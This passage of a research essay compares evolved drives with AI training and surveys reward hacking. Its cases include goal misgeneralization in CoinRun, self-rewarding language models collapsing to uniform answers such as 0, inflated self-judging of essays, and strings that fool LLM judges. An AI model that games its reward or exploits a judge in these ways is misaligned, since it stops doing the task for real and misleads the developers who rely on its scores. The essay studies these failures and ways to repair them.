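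This is better evidence for the source view than the traps are. Training a reward model to predict judgments penalizes every inaccuracy that shows up in the data, but evolution can preserve or even favour an inaccuracy as long as the resulting behaviour succeeds. Some of the distortions Batali and Grundy found exploit regularities in the agents' world, so they could become harmful if those regularities disappeared.

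In an experiment by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), simulated agents also had to survive and reproduce, but the experimenters set the learning reward by hand. Agents rewarded only for energy mated less until the experimenters rewarded mating too. The hand-written reward had left out something essential, as the source view predicts. An inherited reward with the same gap would tend to die out, because agents with it would leave no offspring.

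### The coin at the end of the level

Goals acquired in training, like evolved drives, form through selection for results, but researchers can control the conditions of training. The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly for the test, agents could miss the coin and carry on to the end of the level.

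*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar experiment. An agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels didn't seek out the coin, and would continue to the right past it. It still collected the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Both agents could pick up coins that happened to lie on their way, and the trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

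Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in random places during training. The more varied the training, the less often agents pursued the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a little variety could be enough. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

These comparisons keep the reward and the game the same and vary only the position of the coin in training. Both the agents that seek coins and those that run past them acquired their goals through training on the reward, so the source of the goal can't explain the difference. The difference depends on how well the training levels separate the coin from the end of the level. The agents that run past the coin lost no points by preferring the right-hand end in any level they trained on. The formula for $W$ describes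 these agents as well as it describes animals, with points in place of offspring.

These agents played one simple game, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often large language models acquire unintended goals. The results are better evidence of how such goals arise, because the experimenters knew the exact training conditions.

### Is evolution a fair model for training?

CoinRun looks like a small version of Hubinger and colleagues' example of people who decide not to have children. Getting the coin corresponds to reproducing, and reaching the right-hand end of the level corresponds to satisfying an evolved drive.

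Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. Pope mainly disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while attempts to control their goals fail, but the argument also covers the goals themselves. Evolution shapes a person's behaviour only indirectly, through a genome, and the brain then learns throughout life from its own reward signals. Pope estimates that a brain, at a conservative two updates per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

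On this account, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of the same system, rather than a single system that trained in one environment and then moved to another. Comparing them is like training one CoinRun agent from scratch on the old levels and another from scratch on new ones, and noticing that they behave differently. To reproduce what evolution did, Pope argues, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

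Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting how AI will develop. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap. It argues that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution irrelevant to every other argument, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. This is a fair reply to Pope's broadest conclusion, but it does not refute his narrower point about separate training runs.

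*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the premise that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. Our species is enormously successful when measured by the number of copies of human genes, but the CoinRun figures show why such a count can't settle what an agent pursues. The trained agent collected the coin in most levels without seeking it. People may likewise have many descendants because the things they want, such as sex and companionship, still usually lead to children. A childless life doesn't always show that a drive has misfired, since human ancestors also had other desires to weigh against having children.

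Pope's distinction separates two meanings of "evolved drive", which is useful even to someone who rejects the conclusion. If the male beetle's attraction to a certain colour and texture is inborn, the beetle resembles the CoinRun agent, since both apply a finished policy in an unfamiliar environment. In addiction, by contrast, the dopamine system evolved, but the habits form during life, with dopamine as their training signal. Dopamine then acts as a reward model, separate from the habits it trains, and addiction is more like overoptimization than like the CoinRun agent running past the coin. Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks are similar to dopamine because they also supply a reward to a learner.

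### What the word "evolved" adds

Evolved proxies do not all fail in the same way. The beetle's mistake appears as soon as there are bottles to find, the addict's grows with use, and the mother's test fails in familiar surroundings because embryos gain by passing it. To tell these cases apart, one has to know whether the environment has shifted, how much pressure the proxy is under, and whether other parties gain by satisfying it. One would ask the same questions about a proxy that a person wrote.

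If a drive evolved, errors that often left an animal's ancestors with fewer offspring should be uncommon, while errors that were rare, harmless or helpful may remain. This prediction follows from selection for results, so the same reasoning applies to the CoinRun agent. A more useful category for both the beetle and the agent is goals that formed through selection for results and then operated under new conditions. This category includes goals acquired in training but excludes reward models, which people fit for accuracy.

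Attributing a failure to a change in conditions requires knowing the earlier conditions. Langosco and colleagues chose their training levels, so they could say in advance which goals the levels did not distinguish. Biologists have to reconstruct ancestral environments from incomplete evidence. They can usually imagine a past in which a behaviour that is harmful today was useful, so such an explanation is convincing only with independent evidence about that past.

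Experimenters could also use CoinRun to test directly whether a goal's source helps predict how it fails. They could evolve one group of players by mutation and selection, keeping those that collected the most coins, and train another group by gradient descent on the same levels. If both groups ran past the coin equally often once it moved, knowing that a goal had evolved would not improve predictions based on the training levels. If the evolved players failed differently, the source would matter even under the same training conditions.

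## Proxies that the optimizer sets for itself

An agent in CoinRun could learn the wrong goal, but it could not change the reward for collecting a coin. When a language model supplies its own standard of success, any training that changes the model also changes the standard. Because the same parameters produce both the answers and the standard, the two share mistakes and may also drift together. If they do drift together, the reward keeps rising and gives no sign of the drift.

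### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* uses majority voting. It samples several answers to a question, say 16, and rewards those that match the most frequent one. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next vote uses samples from the updated model.

There is a respectable argument for trusting such a vote. If each of $N$ answers is independently right with probability $p$, then according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) the majority is right with probability

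$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

When $p$ is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as $N$ grows. With $p=0.6$, it is about 65 percent for 3 answers and 98 percent for 101.

The argument fails on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 is a common mistake. A model gives 10 in 8 of 16 samples, 5 in 6 samples and something else in 2. The vote picks 10, so the eight wrong responses get a reward of 1 and the six correct ones get 0. Drawing more samples would only make 10 more likely to win, because every sample comes from the same model.

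He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. If training against one fixed vote ran to completion, the share $p$ of responses that give the majority answer would become

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at about 1.44, $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, and each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. In five rounds the share of "10 cents" rises from 50 percent to 67, 80, 89, 94 and finally 97 percent, while the share of "5 cents" falls from 37.5 to about 2 percent. The average reward has nearly doubled, and the model hardly ever gets the question right. Once all the samples agree, comparing them gives no signal that could undo the mistake.

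Real training moves only part of the way towards $p'$ at each step. He and colleagues prove that if the winner of the vote never changes and its share keeps rising, the model ends up giving its initial majority answer every time. (Strictly, the steps must also not shrink too fast, or the share could level off below 100 percent.) They call this *sharpening*. It helps on questions where the initial majority answer is right and hurts on the others.

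A wrong vote does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. If all 16 samples on a harder question are wrong and the most common answer appears only three times, the vote wrongly rewards three responses but correctly gives the other 13 a reward of 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a *TTRL* run in which, at the start, only 37 percent of the votes were right but 92 percent of the rewards were. The 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds because, for a model that answers 13 percent of questions correctly, a reward of 0 for everything would be right 87 percent of the time.

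### Rewarding confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being sure of itself. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A reward can measure how concentrated those probabilities are. *Self-certainty*, for instance, is their average distance from a uniform distribution, in which every token would be equally likely. A second reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens the model wrote,

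$$r(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and a third penalizes the average entropy, or uncertainty, per token.

These quantities are used in the hope that a model is more confident when it is right, but none of them depends on whether the answer is correct, and some can rise for trivial reasons. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores about 0.35 under the product and a 100-token response about 0.00003, so the product strongly favours short responses. Averaging can instead favour long, repetitive ones. If a model adds 450 tokens of almost perfectly predictable repetition to a 50-token response with an average entropy of 0.5, the average drops to about 0.05.

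### Three patterns of collapse

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards of this kind. With the majority-voting reward, the model at first matched or beat one trained on the true answers, but its accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising.

They tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually degraded, and combining the most stable choices only postponed the collapse to about step 1,000. The five rewards failed in three ways:

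| Reward | What raises it | Pattern of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement between final answers | Gradual degradation |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform | Gradual degradation |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Two entropy-based rewards | Low average uncertainty per token | Repetition |

All five proxies came from the policy itself, so a reader could have predicted each one's pattern from the arithmetic of its reward, but not from its source. He and colleagues think correcting the product for length would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. That correction would not change the proxy's source.

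In the *Co-rewarding* (2025) experiments, models that collapsed while training on mathematics with self-certainty or entropy rewards also got worse at coding and general knowledge. Collapse under majority voting barely affected performance on those tasks, perhaps because it corrupted only the final answer and left most of the reasoning intact.

The timing of the collapse depended heavily on the model. He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards were accurate. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models from three families reached that point after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from ordinary training on true answers. How soon the same reward fails therefore depends on the policy, specifically on what the model knew beforehand.

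### Zero for every question

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model's scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They examined its responses at step 846 to two unrelated questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel turned by a constant torque against friction. The model's reasoning reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the samples agreed on 0, so they all earned the full reward.

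The bat-and-ball failure requires the policy and the standard to share a mistake. In this case the reasoning was sound, but the policy had moved the standard to an answer that was easy to agree on. To exploit a flawed hand-written checker, a policy must find the particular triggers for the flaw, whereas under a majority vote any answer succeeds if every sample gives it.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that, because the reward depends only on agreement, a policy that gives the same response to every input earns the maximum reward. This is a rare case of someone predicting the form of a failure, but the prediction came from reading the reward formula. It would apply equally to any scheme that rewarded only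 agreement, whoever designed it.

The policy mattered here as well. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics, whereas self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, gained nothing from majority voting on mathematics. But after they trained the base version of that model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, majority voting produced substantial gains.

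### Why wrong votes can still teach

Training on few problems seems to prevent the collapse. He and colleagues ran 600 steps of majority-vote training on sets of different sizes. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. A model can train on the unlabelled questions of the test it is about to take, and such sets are usually small. *TTRL* used this method to raise one model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

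In one experiment, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the initial majority was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the votes was right, yet the model had improved on other competition problems. They suspect that with so few problems, a model memorises isolated answers and otherwise changes little. That could explain why the wrong votes did no harm on other problems, but not why the model improved on them.

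Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for such gains. Each training step adds up adjustments from many questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. They estimate that at practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect even on its own question, and the overall effect of wrong votes depends on whether the errors from different questions push in the same direction.

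Suppose every question pushes the model one unit in a useful direction that all the questions share, while each error pushes it five units in a random direction. With 100 questions, the useful pushes add up to 100 units and the errors to about 50, because random pushes mostly cancel. With 10,000 questions, the totals are 10,000 and about 500. But if all the errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 50,000 units, five times the useful total.

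Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by measuring the cosine between the majority-vote update and an update based on true answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction. After correction for sampling noise, it was 1 within the margin of error for every model. They then deliberately reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 20 percent at random left the cosine at about 1, but reversing the same proportion by a rule that picked the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones cut it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31 percent, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the one based on true answers.

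They also scored the same responses with a reward model trained by other researchers. Its cosine was 0.982, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote. The difference is small, but it is evidence against the idea that a standard is worse because it comes from the policy. The reward model's preferences apply to every question, whereas the vote's errors were specific to individual questions.

These are measurements of single steps, mostly at the start of training. Wilson and colleagues ran full training on only one model and analysed about 20 steps of it. On MATH-500, the most common of 64 answers was right for 74.7 percent of problems before training, 77.2 percent after majority-vote training and 84.5 percent after training on true answers. Errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than random ones would have. The result is therefore consistent with the later collapse and may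 help explain it. A policy that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every question, which is the worst case in the arithmetic above.

Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when training repeats the same questions until the errors add up. This prediction looks harder to reconcile with the experiments on small sets, where runs on 32 problems repeated each problem hundreds of times without a general collapse. Perhaps the errors did accumulate but affected only those problems, as the memorisation hypothesis would suggest.

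Voting can still do harm when a run is stable. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on the AIME 2024 questions. With voting, agreement rose faster than in training on the true answers, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5 to 22.1 percent, while training on the true answers raised it to 62.7 percent. The last figure is a ceiling, since the model was learning the answers to the test itself, but the gap shows how much the model failed to learn from voting.

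### An author and a judge in one conversation

A model can exploit its own standard without any change to its parameters. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024, not the team that wrote the traffic proxies) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays. One instance, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. Another instance, the author, rewrote the essay. They repeated this five times. Human readers, most of them with degrees in the humanities, rated every version by the same rubric without seeing the conversation.

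The judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the readers agreed that the essays kept improving. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and human ratings of its essays were still rising at the end.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This is the argument from shared errors. But in one of their controls, a fresh instance of GPT-3.5 scored each essay in isolation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. That instance had the same parameters as the judge in the conversation, so shared parameters alone can't explain why that judge's scores were inflated.

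The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier drafts. The gap was no longer statistically significant when one saw more drafts than the other, so the conversation history seems to have mattered. The experiment never paired the author with a judge from a different model, so we can't tell whether that would have prevented the divergence.

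Newer results complicate the worry about a standard that drifts with the policy, because freezing the standard did not help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with self-certainty in which the policy exploited a frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy held up for the full 150 steps. In longer runs by other researchers, the changing scorer also collapsed. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave a much less useful update.

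### When people adopt the metric

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a human counterpart in *Value Capture* (2024). A person begins with rich values that are often hard to put into words. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, which takes over in their reasoning. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the steps. A scholar who wanted to understand something starts choosing projects for the citations they will bring.

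The residents of Hanoi produced rat tails to get money, whereas a captured person wants the number itself, like the second of the two students in *AI Deception*, who wants the A+. This makes the failure harder for the captured person to notice. The French officials could compare the heap of tails with the rats still alive underground, because they still cared about getting rid of the rats. Someone who walks on a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps has evidence that something is wrong, but no longer gives much weight to the health concerns that would make the pain matter.

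Nguyen's account is philosophical and doesn't measure how often this happens. Calling these proxies "self-set" is also a stretch, because a company or a ranking body made the number and the person only decided, perhaps unconsciously, to treat it as an aim. Part of Nguyen's concern is that institutions design such measures to work for everyone, so people who adopt them stop fitting their values to their own lives.

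### Who sets a self-set proxy?

The same doubt arises about majority voting. Engineers decided to sample 16 answers, count them and reward agreement. One could call this a hand-written rule with an obvious omission, since it ignores whether the answer is correct. The answer 0, the very short responses and the repetition all fit that description, and a careful reader of the rule could have foreseen them.

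The description doesn't fit the bat-and-ball example. Nobody could tell from the voting rule alone that it would reward "10 cents", because the result depends on the model's own answers, and the same rule rewards "5 cents" in a better model. The engineers' rule and the policy's targets each introduce their own errors, and only the targets are "self-set".

Even for the targets, the source is probably not what matters. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting them, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. Although the policy and the judge were the same model, He et al. classify this reward as external because checking a sum is much easier than finding one and the result doesn't depend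 on the model's opinion. The check was not foolproof, since a base model learned with only one of the two judging prompts they tried.

A separate source does not guarantee an independent check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes. A policy trained on such a panel's verdicts could have its misconceptions confirmed even though the judges are separate models.

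The lack of an independent check therefore explains these failures better than the proxy's source does. The source is still a useful warning, because a standard that the policy produces is not independent unless something else, such as arithmetic, makes it so. Refining the vote does not make it independent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that activates when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, and notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

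Without a check, healthy-looking figures can also hide the damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, self-rewarded models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and newly learned only 0.7 percent, while their average accuracy held steady or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more consistent on the problems it can still solve. Neither the reward nor the average would have revealed the loss, but true answers to even some of the problems could have.

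## Does knowing the source help to repair a proxy?

A proxy's source might determine who can repair it and how, even if knowing the source does little to help predict failure. Engineers can edit a written rule, but they have to retrain a learned judge because it has no single line to correct, and nobody can rewrite an animal's hunger.

### Rewriting a rule or a test

Gupta and Joshi describe several repairs to written checks. In one study of models that use software tools, tightening the grading scripts cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the models' success at their tasks. Researchers have mostly tried such repairs on models that were already trained, so a model still in training might find loopholes in the new scripts. In the logic puzzles where models listed objects instead of finding a rule, a redesigned checker kept the training reward close to the true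 reward during training.

An engineer cannot tell which tests to fix just from knowing that people wrote them. For the short programming problems in MBPP, an audit of 16 responses per task predicted which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

The repair can also come from a different source than the proxy. For example, Huang and colleagues had a learned verifier recheck a program's rejections. In another experiment, a small verifier used this way raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6 percent slower.

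### Retraining a judge on what fooled it

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, collected short strings that led language models to accept wrong answers. They then fine-tuned judges on 10,000 examples each, half of them correct answers to accept and the rest wrong answers or misleading strings to reject.

To test one hardened judge, they used it to train a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. Ten runs used the original judge and ten used the hardened one, and each run produced 8,000 responses:

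| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct responses, by a rough automatic check (%) | 15.4 | 19.0 |

A few very bad runs inflate the average for the original judge, but the median also fell by about three quarters. Hardening also helped against an exploit that was not among the collected strings. In these runs and a similar set on easier problems, false positives from that exploit fell from 11,594 to 74.

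However, new triggers still fooled the hardened judges. A fresh search found 3,954 strings that the earlier search had missed, and at least one of them fooled the hardened judge from the training runs on 10.25 percent of questions. The earlier strings left out of its fine-tuning fooled it on only 0.42 percent. Part of the increase may come from testing more strings, since a question counted if any one string succeeded. Across the four hardened judges in this test, the rate for new strings ranged from 8.75 to 31 percent.

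The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Before retraining, strings held back from training fooled the judge Omni-Judge on 30 percent of questions. Retraining it on the ten strings the search found most often raised this to 98 percent, while ten strings chosen for variety lowered it to 4 percent. Someone who knew only that the judge was learned would know to retrain it, but might choose examples that made it worse.

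### Adding proofs to a majority vote

Self-generated rewards tend to collapse because nothing outside the model corrects them. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof checker to majority voting. The model answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer goes to Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. If Lean accepts a proof of that answer, every response that gave it earns 1 and the others earn 0. If Lean accepts no proof, responses with the majority answer earn slightly less than zero, and the others earn more if they agree with one another.

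Suppose five responses to the bat-and-ball problem give 10 cents, two give the correct answer of 5 cents, and one gives 20 cents. A plain vote would reward the five wrong responses. If Lean finds no proof for 10 cents, those five each earn about −0.002, the two correct responses earn about 0.11 each, and the 20-cent response earns about −0.20. This fallback helps here because the larger minority is right, but it could equally favour a wrong minority answer.

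Chen and colleagues trained three models and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks:

| Model | Majority vote | Majority vote with proofs | True answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

The proofs helped all three models, but about 15 percent of the answers the system accepted were wrong. These mistakes came from errors in translating each problem into formal language, which other software has to do before Lean can check anything.

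Another of their comparisons makes the close match with true answers less convincing. In one variant, they rewarded the majority answer even when Lean had not proved it. By their formula, this is the same reward as a plain majority vote, since the majority answer earns 1 whether or not Lean has proved it. Yet Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 28.26 with the variant and 32.64 with the plain vote. Chen and colleagues blame the reinforcement of false consensus, but that should affect both versions equally. Either the versions differed in a way the formula omits, or repeated runs can differ by more than 4 points, in which case the gap of 0.16 between proofs and true answers means little.

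Other experiments suggest that limited outside checking can be enough if it targets the right problems. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, true answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the experimenters targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

Outside checks can also help a hand-written proxy. Egashira and colleagues, who planted triggers in a rule-based checker, switched to a reliable checker at regular intervals. With a reliable check every ten steps, policies that would have levelled off kept improving. Preventing collapse required a reliable check every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

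### Restraining a drive

Evolved drives leave fewer options. Selection would take many generations to replace the beetle's attraction to brown bottles, but people could clear the bottles away. Parents can keep sweets out of the house, and a government can restrict the sale of an addictive drug. These measures change only how often something triggers the drive, not the drive itself. A restriction is also a written rule that may leave something out. For example, a ban on one drug may lead people to another.

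Goals that a policy acquires in training are easier to repair, because developers can change the training and start again. When models had learned to cheat from a small number of examples, removing the examples that scored poorly on the true reward removed the cheating.

### Penalizing departures from familiar behaviour

Clearing away the bottles keeps the beetle in conditions where its drive still works. Designers can do something similar with any proxy by keeping the policy close to behaviour for which the proxy is reliable.

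*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed the definition of reward hacking that Liu and colleagues use, which covers both hand-written and learned rewards. A proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a baseline policy produces. Optimizing the proxy counts as hacking if it yields less true reward than the baseline policy does. Average speed qualifies as a proxy in the traffic simulation because it goes with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving.

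Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's gains over the baseline, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the new policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ is how often the baseline does. The divergence $\chi^2$ is large when the new policy often does things that the baseline rarely does.

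Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 5, the formula allows it to have fallen by as much as 0.43.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies to maximize the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This penalizes rare behaviour much more than the usual KL penalty, which can miss heavy-tailed errors. For the policy that produces one-in-a-million outputs 1 percent of the time, $\chi^2$ is about 100, while the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. The guarantee still requires both rewards to have finite variance, so it would not cover the heaviest-tailed errors.

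Their penalty also takes into account the situations a policy reaches, while the usual one only compares the policy's choices in each situation with the baseline's. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time may look almost the same as the baseline, but over many doses the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on four hand-written rewards and one learned reward, which came from a small reward model with a larger one as the true goal. These are the median true rewards from five runs, where higher is better:

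| Task | Source of the proxy | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic (thousands) | Written | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Written | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | Written | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | Written | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot responses | Learned | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

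All five policies ended up below the baseline without a penalty and above it with the $\chi^2$ penalty, so the repair worked for both sources. The size of the improvement varied widely among the hand-written rewards. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.4 on the insulin task and −2.65 on the pandemic task. The penalty achieved about 86 percent of the improvement over the baseline that this training achieved on the insulin task, but only about 11 percent on the pandemic task.

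These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at its best strength, which they found using the true reward. A practitioner who could measure the true reward that easily would have less need for a proxy.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues take this approach further and do not trust any single proxy. They consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy under the baseline policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. With the same notation, a policy's gain on that worst reward is

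$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

In the example with $\chi^2$ at 1.25, this guarantees a gain of 0.50 standard deviations instead of 0.41. With $\chi^2$ at 5, it limits the loss to 0.40 instead of 0.43.

Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' on worst-case reward and remained competitive on true reward. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how far a policy has departed from the baseline, and part of the difference arose because Laidlaw and colleagues had trained theirs too little. Training it more thoroughly made their policies more robust too.

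In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Engineers can then see which features would hurt the policy most if the proxy weighted them wrongly. But this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features that were missing in training, and hand-written rules often leave out features.

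On the chatbot task, Liu and colleagues also tried combining several reward models, a repair designed for learned rewards. This raised the true reward only slightly above the baseline's and gave a lower worst-case reward than their own method. An engineer could use both kinds of repair by combining several reward models and then applying the penalty to the result.

Someone still has to choose $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the learned reward and ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 for the hand-written ones. These are tuned settings, not measured correlations, but they don't suggest that a proxy's source determines how cautious a policy should be.

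### When no penalty is strong enough and weak enough

A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour can't distinguish cheating from a new and better way to do the task. Suppose the baseline policy earns 10 points on the proxy, a policy that does the task well earns 14, and a cheating policy earns 20. The good policy's divergence from the baseline is 2 and the cheating policy's is 3. The good policy beats the baseline only if the penalty is below 2 points per unit of divergence, and beats the cheating policy only if the penalty is above 6, so no penalty rate makes the good policy score highest.

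*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a test for this problem in four simple grid worlds. The experimenters trained one policy on the true reward and another that exploited the proxy, and compared both with a safe starting policy. In many cases, no penalty of any strength ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

The guarantees also don't apply to anything the baseline policy never does, because such behaviour has no effect on the correlation. Liu and colleagues found that their estimates of divergence could miss behaviour very rare under the baseline, and they left that problem open.

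### Measuring errors during training

A practitioner can learn more about what needs repair from a proxy's errors on the policy's own outputs than from the proxy's source. Two learned judges in *AdvJudge-Zero* illustrate this. The collected strings fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96 percent of questions in three of four datasets, but a small policy trained on its verdicts did not collapse, because the policy never produced those strings. The same strings fooled general-verifier on fewer than 4 percent of questions in every dataset, yet all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed after it approved unfinished solutions. Huang and colleagues had gotten their best results by using this same verifier to recheck answers that a program had rejected.

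Checking a sample of the responses each judge accepted in training would have revealed the difference, though neither the source nor a test with fixed triggers would have predicted these outcomes. Exploitation also makes errors easier to find by making them more common. A random sample of 100 accepted responses will usually miss an error that occurs once in 1,000, but will almost never miss it if training raises its share to 1 in 10.

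Measured error rates can also guide the repair. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small verifier checked about 10 percent of a rule's rejections during training to estimate how often the rule rejected correct answers. Adjusting the training for that rate raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. The same adjustment failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. An error rate is therefore most useful together with examples of the errors.

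Knowing the source becomes useful once someone has found an error, because it narrows the choice between editing a rule, retraining a judge and bringing in an outside check. Learning the source also takes no effort, whereas measuring errors requires a more trusted check that the policy has not learned to exploit, which can be hard to find. In another study in the survey, policies trained on judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to produce responses that also exploited the stronger judge the researchers used as the true goal.
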